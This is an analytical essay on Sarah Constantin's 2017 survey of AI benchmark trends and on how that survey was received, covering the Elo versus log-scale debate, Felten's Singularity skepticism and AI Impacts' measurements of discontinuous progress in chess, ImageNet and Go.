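# Sarah Constantin's "Performance Trends in AI" (2017) and its reception

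## What the essay measured and what it concluded

Sarah Constantin published *Performance Trends in AI* on her blog, Otium, on 28 January 2017. It surveys how well computers had performed over the years at chess, Go, arcade games, image recognition, speech recognition, translation and a few language tests. Constantin asked how much deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, had improved on earlier methods at each task. Deep learning had dominated image recognition since 2012, and it became much more widely known in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. By January 2017 few people doubted that deep learning worked, but the size of its advantage on each task was less clear.

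Constantin trained as a mathematician, focusing on applied harmonic analysis, and earned a degree from Princeton in 2010 and a doctorate from Yale in 2015. She has worked in data science and machine learning at companies including Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics. She did not write as a deep learning specialist, and said in a companion essay the following month, *strong ai isn't here yet* (Constantin, 2017), that she was still trying to get up to speed in the field.

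### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, which lets people compare AI systems over time. For image and speech recognition, the usual score is an error rate, the share of images or words a system gets wrong. Translation researchers often use BLEU, a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how many words and short runs of words a machine translation shares with a reference translation. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, in which a given rating gap always implies the same expected result. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much.

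Constantin checked each record for discontinuities, meaning advances well above what the past trend predicted. She set no numerical threshold.

| Task | Measure | Trend Constantin saw | Did deep learning break the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of the best engines | Roughly linear, with a jump in 2008 | No |
| Go | Elo rating | AlphaGo well ahead of older programs, with far more hardware and data | No |
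| Atari games | Score relative to a human tester | Apparently exponential | Ambiguous |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Accuracy | Sharp rise from 2012, then a levelling-off | Yes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Error rate | Large early gains, then a levelling-off | Large gain, no separate verdict |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | A jump in 2011, further gains since | Yes |
| Translation | BLEU, human ratings | No clear trend | Ambiguous |
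| Language tests | Scores on three tests | Roughly steady rise | No |

### Games

Constantin's two chess charts, one of them from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, show the ratings of the best engines over time. She saw a roughly straight line apart from a jump in 2008, which she attributed to hardware. The engine at the jump, Rybka 2.3.1, searched a tree of possible moves and did not use deep learning. Her evidence on deep learning in chess was a single program, Giraffe, which Matthew Lai had built at Imperial College London in 2015. Its Elo rating was 2412, about the level of engines from the late 1990s. Constantin didn't count this heavily against the method. She found learning to predict good moves more impressive than brute-force calculation, and thought it quite possible that such engines would improve with tuning.

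Constantin took her Go figures from DeepMind's AlphaGo paper in *Nature*. AlphaGo was clearly stronger than Crazy Stone, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo, earlier programs that used neither deep learning nor GPUs (the graphics chips on which most deep learning runs). She did not call this a break because AlphaGo also used much more hardware and data. She cited Miles Brundage, who wrote about AI forecasting on his own blog, for the view that the result was not very surprising given those inputs and the effort behind it. Brundage had also graphed the AlphaGo team's tests of the program on different amounts of hardware. Exponential growth in hardware produced only linear growth in Elo, or somewhat less. Constantin wrote that doing better than that would also require better algorithms.

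The Atari measure is a linear scale on which random play scores 0% and a professional human tester scores 100%. DeepMind's system learned from screen images by trial and reward, and it had already passed the human level on many games. Constantin pointed out that most of the method was old. Q-learning, which the system used to estimate the value of each move, dated from 1989, and the newer part was the convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) that did the estimating.

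Constantin took the Atari trend from Brundage's blog, where it looked exponential. Brundage was more careful in a forecasting post that same month. In early 2016 he had drawn both a straight line and an exponential curve through the median scores, and the newest results landed near both. He leaned towards the exponential, with 60% confidence that the best median would reach 400–500% by the end of 2017. Constantin had no scores from before deep learning to compare with these, so she did not judge whether deep learning had caused a break in the trend.

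She also watched the programs play. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the system had found the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. But it moved its bar in erratic jerks, whereas a player who understood reflection would move the bar to where the ball was going to land. She called this creative learning without conceptual learning. She did not quantify the observation, but she based much of her later discussion of the method's limits on it.

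### Images and speech

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used in an image recognition contest. Constantin saw a dramatic improvement in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's deep learning entry won, and then a flattening, which she thought might be the top of an S-shaped curve. Within a month, in *more on progress in image recognition*, Constantin (2017) took back the claim of a slowdown but kept her claim about the 2012 jump. She reasoned that accuracy has to flatten because it cannot go above 100%.

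She had a second reason for expecting diminishing returns. A paper from the Chinese company Baidu charted a network's accuracy against training time on different numbers of GPUs. More GPUs made training faster, but each doubling added only a fixed amount of speed. In a contest with a time limit, then, doubling the hardware would improve accuracy less than proportionally.

The MNIST figures come from the website of the neural network researcher Yann LeCun. The best programs of 1998 had error rates of 0.7–0.8%. The best rate fell to 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% within twenty. Constantin summed this up as five years to halve the error and then twenty years to halve it again. But the twenty years count from 1998, so the second, approximate halving took only ten to fifteen years. MNIST is also a poor test of her main question. The leading programs of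 1998 were already convolutional networks, so the record mostly compares newer neural networks with older ones.

Speech recognition had been improving quickly before deep learning, although the error rate on conversational speech had stalled well above 10%. In 2011 researchers combined deep networks with hidden Markov models, the statistical models of sound sequences that the field already used, and Constantin saw a clear jump in performance. For the years since then she relied largely on data from companies. Nuance's dictation software had improved steadily, at a rate she thought plausibly exponential, and Baidu's Mandarin recognition had improved even faster. On Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the best result as of 2016 was Microsoft's word error rate of 6.3%.

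Constantin judged that machines were still far from human accuracy in speech, which was contestable even then. In the same month, Brundage called progress in speech very fast and gave a 60% chance that systems would beat the average human on most recognised benchmarks by the end of 2017.

### Translation and language

Constantin had the most trouble measuring progress in translation. In OpenMT, a machine translation contest, the top BLEU score for Arabic to English was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012. For Chinese to English, it was 0.30 in 2008 and 0.32 in 2012. Constantin concluded that the scores showed no improvement at all, but allowed that BLEU might be a poor measure of translation quality. BLEU scores also depend on the text being translated, so results from different years' tests are hard to compare. Both contests predate neural translation, so their results are not evidence about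 deep learning.

Constantin cited Google's 2016 neural translation system, which scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. These scores were no better than the range of 0.25–0.45 that she gave for Tilde, a translation company, in 2012. Yet she reported that human judges rated the neural translations 60–87% better. Because the two measures gave conflicting results, she left open whether the neural system was an improvement.

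The language tests came from a wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which lists the best published result on each task.

- On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, programs had improved roughly linearly until they matched the average US college applicant. None of them used deep learning.
- On question answering, where the program picks out the sentences that answer a question, scores had risen steadily with a jump around 2006. Neural networks came in only in 2014 and were no great advance on the best models of 2013.
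- On deciding whether one passage paraphrases another, the rise had lasted a decade, and the top system used matrix factorisation, an older statistical technique.

### The verdict

Constantin concluded that deep learning had produced discontinuous jumps over earlier trends in image recognition and speech recognition, but not in strategy games or natural language processing. She called the results for arcade games and machine translation ambiguous, the first because there was no earlier comparison and the second because the metrics differed. Her claim about games was a little weaker at the start of the essay, where she wrote only that a discontinuity was not clear.

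The essay found steady progress in the language tests and, apart from 2008, in chess, but it found the sharpest effect of deep learning in two other fields. People who remember it as a finding that AI progress was steady leave out those two fields. Constantin does use the word "steady" in her follow-up post on images, but she is describing progress since the advent of deep learning, after the jump had happened.

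Constantin did not treat hardware consistently across the cases. She discounted AlphaGo's lead in Go because of the hardware behind it, but she called the jumps in image and speech recognition discontinuous and added only near the end of the essay that they might not exceed what extra processing power would have produced. By the standard she applied to ImageNet, AlphaGo would probably have counted as a discontinuity, and discounting for hardware might have made ImageNet's 2012 jump look smaller. The essay's most striking contrast, between perception and strategy games, is therefore partly due to this inconsistency.

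She offered an explanation for the contrast, which she labelled speculative. Convolutional networks seemed to her to mimic the sensory cortex, so deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than symbols. Because performance in games had improved in step with processing power, she thought far-superhuman ability was more likely in game-like problems than elsewhere. She saw no empirical evidence that the algorithms of the day were heading in the near future toward general AI, meaning a single system able to do most kinds of intellectual work.

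### Where the numbers came from

Constantin collected other people's figures and ran no experiments of her own. Her sources were journal papers, contest results, company announcements, LeCun's website, the computational linguists' wiki and Brundage's blog, and she often reproduced their charts unchanged. This let her cover eight areas by herself in one essay, but it also limits the conclusions the essay can support.

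Many of the series are short. The Go comparison uses a handful of programs, and the translation contest covers two years. Constantin didn't fit any curves or draw error bars, so descriptions like "roughly linear" and "plausibly exponential" are her judgments by eye. With few points, the eye can't reliably tell a linear trend from an exponential one, as Brundage's Atari scores had just shown. Brundage had said that a serious version of his own Atari extrapolation would include error bars, and he recommended basing them on the number of data points and how variable technological progress has been.

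The data also have a selection effect, because Constantin could only graph tasks that people had been scoring for years. For some of the recent speech and translation results, the companies selling the systems reported the scores themselves. The 2012 jump on ImageNet is large enough to hold up despite these problems, but less striking claims, such as the absence of any deep learning effect in paraphrase detection, are much less secure.

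### Who used the essay

The most substantial use of the essay came within months, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) gathered problems, metrics and results from the research literature into one public notebook, with support from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. They name Constantin's essay among eight sources that inspired the project or whose data they merged into it. The credit also appears in *AI metrics*, their code repository for the project. They don't specify which numbers came from her. The same list includes the Swedish chess ratings and Brundage's measurements, so they would probably have had some of the data she collected even without her essay.

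Their notebook also corrected some of the faults in her material. Eckersley and Nasser plotted English-to-German BLEU scores on the 2014 and 2015 news tests as two separate series, and they labelled Atari results by how each game began, since a program's score can depend on the starting position. They added areas she had not covered, including reading comprehension and answering questions about pictures. But the project was active only during 2017, and the page is now an archive.

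The evidence after that is thin. AI Impacts' *AI performance trends*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, refers readers to two collections of benchmark data, one of which is the EFF's. Katja Grace last edited the page in February 2023, when the EFF data were more than five years old. Constantin's name is not on the page, so the connection to her essay is indirect.

Constantin shared the essay on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, the day it came out. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, the post has 14 points and five comments, which was typical for that week. A later LessWrong thread discussed a chess graph she had used, and another disputed her companion essay. There are few other direct citations. The chess ratings and contest results were already public, so later work that resembles hers is not necessarily based on it.

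## Linear or exponential: how the scale decides the shape

Constantin wrote in her opening summary that, in games, exponential growth in data and computing power yields exponential gains in raw performance ("you get out what you put in"). In her discussion of AlphaGo, she wrote that exponential growth in hardware yields only linear gains in Elo. These claims are compatible because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

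### Ratings and odds

An Elo rating E corresponds to a strength Q = 10^(E/400). The ratio of two players' strengths is the ratio of the points they can expect to take from each other, with a draw worth half a point to each. A lead of 100 rating points makes the ratio 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, so the stronger player can expect 64% of the points. Another 100 rating points multiply the ratio by 1.78 again, to 3.16 to 1, and a lead of 400 makes it 10 to 1. Because adding to a rating multiplies the ratio, a program whose rating rises linearly improves its ratio against any fixed opponent exponentially.

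Suppose that compute, the amount of calculation available to a program, doubles every two years, and that the best program's Elo rating rises by 50 points a year. The rating then rises by 100 points per doubling of compute. Over ten years, compute grows 32-fold and the rating rises by 500 points, which gives the best program odds of about 18 to 1 of beating its predecessor from ten years earlier. At these rates, the odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.83. The rating would have to rise by about 120 points per doubling of compute for the odds to double as well.

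This is only an illustration. Part of the Elo gain in chess came from better software, so hardware alone would have a lower exponent. The exponent also depends on how fast hardware is assumed to improve, and falls to 0.62 if compute doubles every eighteen months. Constantin's "you get out what you put in" is a fair summary of the odds if the exponent is near 1, but too generous if it is much lower.

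She applied the same reasoning to Atari, where she thought an exponential rise in scores could still be linear in Elo. That step is shakier, because a program that scores four times as many points as the human tester would not necessarily win four games for every one it lost. If both play consistently, it would win every game.

### The correction on image recognition

Constantin first suggested that deep learning might be getting close to its limits on ImageNet and MNIST because the curves for both were flattening. She withdrew the claim after someone pointed out that accuracy can't exceed 100%. She added a note admitting the mistake at the top of the essay and left the original text unchanged.

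Her follow-up post of 20 February 2017 used a different measure, the negative log error, which is minus the logarithm of the error rate. Consider a system whose error rate halves three times:

| Error rate | Accuracy | Negative log error (base 2) | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.32 | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.32 | 10 |
| 5% | 95% | 4.32 | 20 |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 5.32 | 40 |

If a system's error rate halves at regular intervals, a graph of its accuracy flattens, since the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. A graph of its negative log error rises in a straight line, by one unit each time. A graph of its number of images per mistake curves upward, because the number doubles at every step.

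Constantin replotted ImageNet and six other image datasets in this way, using a crowdsourced collection of papers and dates. ImageNet now looked linear. The other datasets, except possibly MNIST, showed a positive trend, and some were clearly linear. Most of the data points came from deep learning systems.

MNIST also looks odd on the new scale, though not in the way she first described. According to the figures in her essay, the best error rate fell by about 0.8 of a halving in the first five years after 1998, hardly moved in the next five, fell by almost 0.8 of a halving in the five after that, and then fell more slowly. The last improvement, from 0.23% to 0.21%, is a difference of two images in a test set of 10,000. When error rates are this low, a logarithmic scale magnifies differences that may be due to chance.

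Constantin concluded from the straight lines that doing the same thing on a larger scale should keep improving narrow AI for a while, because the marginal returns to GPUs and training data had been more or less constant. But she had plotted performance against years, and assumed that computing power was growing exponentially over those years. A straight line then means that each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction, so returns are constant per doubling but fall with each GPU added. If going from one GPU to two halves the error, the next halving takes two more GPUs and the one after that takes four more.

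The correction also weakens Constantin's case for expecting far-superhuman ability mainly in game-like problems. Returns to processing power had looked better in games than in image recognition, but much of the difference came from measuring games by odds and images by raw accuracy. With both on logarithmic scales, she found that the two looked "quite similar".

### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the straight line in chess to argue against the Singularity, the idea that machines will improve their own intelligence at a runaway rate. *Singularity Skepticism 2*, the second post in his series on the subject, appeared on 4 January on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). It included an EFF graph of more than thirty years of chess ratings. The EFF's notebook had credited Constantin, but Felten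 did not mention her. The ratings had risen almost linearly while computing capacity and chess algorithms both improved exponentially.

Felten was arguing against the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence brought only linear improvements in its ability to design others. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a long time T, it would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Between year 100 and year 1,000, intelligence would increase about 15-fold, compared with 10-fold if growth were linear. Felten said that nobody could know whether machine design works like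 this, but he found it very plausible and thought that believers in an explosion had the burden of showing otherwise.

Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential improvement in quality. Felten replied four days later in *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He defined an alternative rating, ExpElo, by exponentiating Elo, which makes it equivalent to the strength Q above. He agreed that the two ratings make identical predictions and that neither is mathematically better. He added that any steadily growing measure can be converted in the same way, so there is always both a linear and an exponential version. He argued for choosing the version that best captures what we mean by intelligence at the task. For chess he chose Elo, because officials had adopted it long before this debate and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

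That is a good reason to describe chess players in Elo, but a weak one for putting Elo into a theory of self-improvement. Felten's equation requires a measure of how fast a machine can improve its successors, and chess federations' use of Elo doesn't show whether that speed follows Elo or the odds. If design ability grew as intelligence to the power 0.83, as the odds did with compute in the illustration above, intelligence would eventually grow as about the sixth power of time. Doubling the time would multiply intelligence by nearly 60, compared with a little more than two in Felten's version. That is still slower than exponential growth, but much faster than linear growth. The chess record supports Felten's doubt about "unquestionably" but does little to show that self-improvement would be slow. The same difficulty affects the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis,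 which, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, also relies on linear gains from exponential growth in hardware.

One commenter, Sami Liedes, thought the choice between Elo and ExpElo missed the point. He argued that we only have an ordering of players from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary and its growth rate isn't evidence of anything general. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have a very clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. He was therefore defending a logarithmic scale for chess but a linear one for images. Error rate is 100% minus accuracy and flattens near perfection for the same reason, so his measure for images was in effect the one Constantin had abandoned a year earlier.

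Chess also has a ceiling. Felten imagined a player who makes a suboptimal move in 1% of positions. In fifty-move games, she would play about half of them perfectly and so take at least 25% of the points from a perfect opponent, which puts her within 200 Elo points of the maximum. Citing research by Ken Regan, he placed perfect play at around 3600, with the best program on his graph, Stockfish, at around 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps at 3500. At the historical rate of 50 points a year, ratings could keep rising for only a couple of years. A logarithmic scale avoids the flattening that a percentage forces on a graph, but the graph will still flatten if the task itself has a limit.

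### The chess graph on LessWrong

The following month Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which examined arguments that AI might advance in a jump around the time it becomes general. On LessWrong, a reader responded to a chess graph that both Grace and Constantin had used. The reader wasn't sure whether to think of chess ratings, and the jump in them, as linear or exponential, and wondered whether the jump meant that general AI was a little closer or a lot closer, if chess skill had anything to do with general intelligence.

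Another reader replied that a jump has only two points, before and after, and any curve will pass through them. The first reader said the question was mostly about the overall trend. A jump in a linear trend surprises people once, and then things go on much as before, but a jump in an exponential trend surprises them more because they already underestimate how fast the curve is rising.

By then the first reader thought chess was clearly a fairly distinct skill from general intelligence, and the confusion was more about how to read such graphs at all. Chess ratings can't settle the original question, because Elo gives the odds between two players and nobody knows how to convert those odds into distance from general AI.

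### Whether any scale is the natural one

The dispute has returned with newer measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that calling AI progress linear or exponential requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. He makes a partial exception for games, where being good is almost the same as winning. There he prefers odds to Elo in one respect, because a strength of zero means always losing and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against everyone. By that standard, ExpElo has at least as good a claim to be natural as the scale Felten chose.

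Even winning is an imperfect measure of skill at the highest level of play. Lewis notes that the best chess engines would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournaments start them from unbalanced positions to tell them apart. The measured gap between two engines then depends partly on which positions the organisers choose.

His account also shows a weakness in negative log error. If each benchmark question is treated as a game that the system wins or loses, 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds and halves the error, so both log odds and negative log error rise substantially. Going from 10% to 20% also more than doubles the odds, but the error falls only from 90% to 80%, so negative log error barely changes. On a benchmark that early systems mostly failed, a steady improvement in the odds would look like acceleration on Constantin's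 scale.

The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis puts the horizon at 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was one of many steps, at about 1.3 doublings.

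Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms to make the trend approximately linear, then looks for a bend. It finds one in three of four measures, including the time horizon, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length. On this scale a straight line means exponential growth in minutes, so an upward bend means even faster growth. But Lewis thinks part of the bend in the time horizon may come from the test. METR joined a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones, and if the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, constant progress would appear to speed up where the two sets meet, even on a logarithmic scale.

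In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob objects mainly to benchmarks that score the fraction completed of a mixed set of tasks, since the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. She is more accepting of Elo, whose units come from the game, and of time horizons, which estimate something in the real world. Her exceptions are reasonable for describing performance in those units, but they don't establish that a unit is worth the same at every level, which an argument about acceleration requires.

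The best scale depends on what the score is for. If every misread image does equal harm, the plain error rate is the right measure, and going from 2% to 1% prevents a tenth as much harm as going from 20% to 10%. To see whether researchers are still finding improvements as regularly as before, negative log error is much better, and Constantin was right to switch to it. Economic value may not follow either measure. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten sketched a simple model in which the value of AI at a task jumps soon after it passes human performance and changes little before or after.

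Some questions can be answered without deciding which scale is natural. The date on which a program first beat a given opponent is the same in Elo and ExpElo. So is the size of a jump measured in years of earlier progress, if the assumed trend is converted along with the data. But the size of the jump changes if someone draws a separate straight line on each scale. Suppose a rating rises by 50 points a year for twenty years and then gains 100 points at once. The jump equals two years of progress on a straight line in Elo, but about sixteen on a straight line through the start and end of the same twenty years in ExpElo. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes a straight line in Elo, which is sensible given how closely the ratings follow one, and its measurements of sudden progress in chess depend on that assumption.

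## Sudden jumps in chess, image recognition and Go

Constantin called an advance a discontinuity when she could see a break in the chart. AI Impacts measures how many years ahead of the earlier trend an advance came, and looks for advances that came more than ten years early. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began two years before her essay and was not a reply to it, but it also came to cover chess and ImageNet, and it contains no jump of more than ten years in either.

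### Measuring a jump in years

To measure a jump, researchers first decide what the earlier trend was and how fast it was rising. They divide the new gain by that rate to get the number of years the old trend would have needed, then subtract the years that passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a century's worth of progress that arrives all at once after a century without any doesn't count as a jump.

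Choosing the trend takes the most judgment. The researchers usually assume that it is linear or exponential, and they calculate its speed from the first and last points of the stretch they have chosen. The choice of trend can determine how many jumps they find. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic, a curve that eventually outpaces any exponential.

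By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. With nuclear weapons, for example, the energy released per weight of explosive jumped by roughly 7,000 years of progress.

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, which it gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Its results therefore don't mean that half of all technologies jump, and it regards its totals as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It judged only 20 of the 88 jumps it found to be robust, meaning that they clearly departed from a well-established trend. The others might only reflect earlier data that were too sparse or noisy to extrapolate.

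Measuring jumps in years is useful to forecasters because it shows how much preparation time is lost. If general AI comes in a ten-year jump, anyone who was planning by the trend has ten years less to prepare. A large jump could also put one developer far ahead of everyone else, whereas with gradual progress somebody else will usually have a system that is nearly as good. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that planning for one party to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead that rivals can't contest, is worthwhile only if a large jump is reasonably likely. The group thought such a jump unlikely, because large jumps are rare in technology generally and none of the arguments for treating AI as an exception convinced it, but it called the question open.

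### Chess: new hardware and a new program

Constantin attributed the 2008 jump in chess ratings to hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had already found a second cause, a new program. Grace reported that late in 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on its list gained 120 points. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3 overtook the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1. Constantin named Rybka 2.3.1, not Deep Rybka 3, as the engine at the jump.

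Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, help separate the causes because neither changed its hardware that year. Grace found that both also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, though by roughly 120 points less than the Swedish list. CEGT's top engines all lost about 200 points at once in 2012, which looks like a change of method and could cast doubt on the list's earlier rise. But a fault in one list wouldn't explain why all three rose together.

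AI Impacts put the jump on the Swedish list at "a bit over five years" in its page on the likelihood of discontinuous progress, and at four years in its later case study of chess. These figures probably agree, because the earlier one is the total progress in the jump, while the later method subtracts the year that passed between the two year-end ratings.

At the long-run rate of 50 points a year, five years of progress is 250 points, so the new computer accounts for about half of the jump and the new program, Deep Rybka 3, for the other 130 points or so. Those 130 points equal about two and a half years of the overall trend. But Grace estimated, from very noisy evidence, that hardware had produced about half of that trend too, which leaves about 25 points a year for software. At that rate, Deep Rybka 3 was equal to about five years of software progress. Constantin was right that deep learning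 had nothing to do with the jump, but she missed a large advance in conventional software.

### ImageNet: three, four or six years

Constantin's clearest example of a sudden jump was the 2012 ImageNet contest, won by AlexNet, a deep learning program that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. The contest had started only in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the lowest error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. An error means that all five of a program's guesses at an image were wrong.

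AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three, four or six years, depending on the scale. The sums are easy to reproduce:

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of progress in 2012 | Jump (minus one year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 0.13 halvings | 0.65 halvings | 5.1 | 4.1 |
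| Reciprocal of error rate | 0.33 images per mistake | 2.22 images per mistake | 6.7 | 5.7 |

None of these comes near ten years, but no program could have made a ten-year jump on the raw error rate. Such a jump within one year requires eleven years of progress, or 26.4 points at 2.4 points a year, and the error rate had only 25.8 points left to fall. A program that labelled every image correctly would have jumped only 9.75 years. On the other two scales, a ten-year jump was possible but very demanding. AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal one. The contest's winners got below 13.3% in 2013 and below 9.7% in 2014.

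The baseline is a bigger problem than the ceiling. The method needs at least two earlier results to calculate the previous rate of progress, and here it has only two, a year apart. AI Impacts concedes that this leaves the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The size of the jump also depends heavily on the 2011 result. If that year's winner had had an error rate of 27.3% instead of 25.8%, the same AlexNet result would have been an eleven-year jump on raw error.

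Luck in the choice of test images probably wouldn't make that much difference. For the 2012 entries, Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval at about half a point either side. But the organisers changed the object categories between 2010 and 2011, and again before the 2012 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the contest kept 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. That is reasonable for a fall from 28.2% to 16.4%, but a gain of 2.4 points could have come partly from an easier set of objects.

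Constantin's claim has better support from a comparison within 2012, when every team faced the same images. The official ImageNet results give AlexNet an error rate of 16.4% with the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra data. The next three teams, all using older methods, had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The best of them was almost ten points behind AlexNet's result with the supplied data, and none had improved on the winning score from 2011. This is strong evidence that deep learning was a much better method, and it doesn't depend on the choice of trend line. It is little help in judging whether jumps of this size are unusual in image recognition, because three annual contests are too few to tell.

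The comparison also doesn't resolve Constantin's doubt about whether the gain was larger than extra processing power would have produced. The Toronto team trained its network on two graphics chips for about a week, which was not a large amount of hardware. But the results don't show how much computing power the other teams used, or what they could have done with more.

### AlphaGo: a real break or a bigger budget

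AI Impacts has no finished case on Go in its published list of jumps. Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, quotes a list of research projects in which the group called recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check. AI Impacts has a separate page on Go, but it covers how long programs took to advance from beginner to champion level. The group had also heard that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but it had not investigated that claim when it wrote its page on the likelihood of jumps.

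So the debate over AlphaGo has relied more on argument than on measurement. Constantin declined to call it a break because it used extra hardware and data, and Brundage, whom she cited, had made the case in more detail. Some experts, including Crazy Stone's designer Rémi Coulom, had thought a program this strong was a decade or more away. Brundage pointed out that others had disagreed. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by only about a year. Progress slowed after his prediction, so extrapolating the trend in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

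Brundage conceded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the simple trend. But small teams with modest hardware had set that trend, and he argued that forecasters should have expected a large company to beat it by spending more. He didn't think AlphaGo was obviously ahead of a trend adjusted for this difference in resources, since hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since long before deep learning, thinks AlphaGo was a real break from the trend. He argued the point in September 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects the usefulness of AI to grow fairly smoothly. In their published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Earlier systems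 had most of AlphaGo's ingredients, but they don't fill the gap on a graph of playing strength.

Yudkowsky was arguing against Christiano's view that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world almost as much. He reasoned that if a program with 95% of AlphaGo's technology could be far weaker at Go, then an AI with 95% of the technology for general intelligence might have very little effect on the world.

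Christiano replied that this kind of jump happens when a large lab takes over from individual programmers, and that even then it is "more like a few years". He would measure progress in Go by how Elo rises with time or with research spending, and he expected the result to look "completely fine", though he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. For general AI, he expected companies to be investing so heavily beforehand that nobody could leap ahead just by being the first to spend a lot.

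Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that progress in Go looked smooth when plotted against spending, but he doubted that general AI would come from the part of the field where everyone was spending. He noted that companies had been investing billions in better software, yet no other medium-sized team with corporate hardware was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo. He saw the same pattern in the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile, each an odd prototype that a small group built on the edge of a much larger field.

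Brundage and Christiano independently arrived at "a few years", which would make AlphaGo comparable to the jumps in chess and ImageNet and put it well below AI Impacts' threshold. Neither showed a calculation, and Yudkowsky gave no figure. Their main disagreement is over whether to adjust for inputs, and the answer depends on the question. Adjusting for DeepMind's budget makes sense when judging how good its ideas were, but not when judging how much warning the Go world had, because a jump caused by money is just as sudden as one caused by an insight.

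For general AI, the adjustment helps only if forecasters can predict the spending. Christiano's argument is convincing for a field where many companies already invest heavily and know roughly what works. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

### Jumps in level and changes in speed

What happens after a jump also matters. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. If it gains an extra 20 points all at once and then returns to its old rate, it stays two years ahead of the old trend. If its yearly gain triples instead, the score is two years ahead after one year and ten years ahead after five. AI Impacts could easily record no jump in that case, because after two unusually fast results in a row, it generally treats the faster rate as the new trend and measures later results against that.

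The 2008 chess jump raised the ratings but did not lastingly speed up progress. Grace found no further progress on the Swedish list up to 2012, when her data from it ended. The ratings made a little over five years of progress in one year and then stayed flat for about four, which left them close to where the old trend would have put them.

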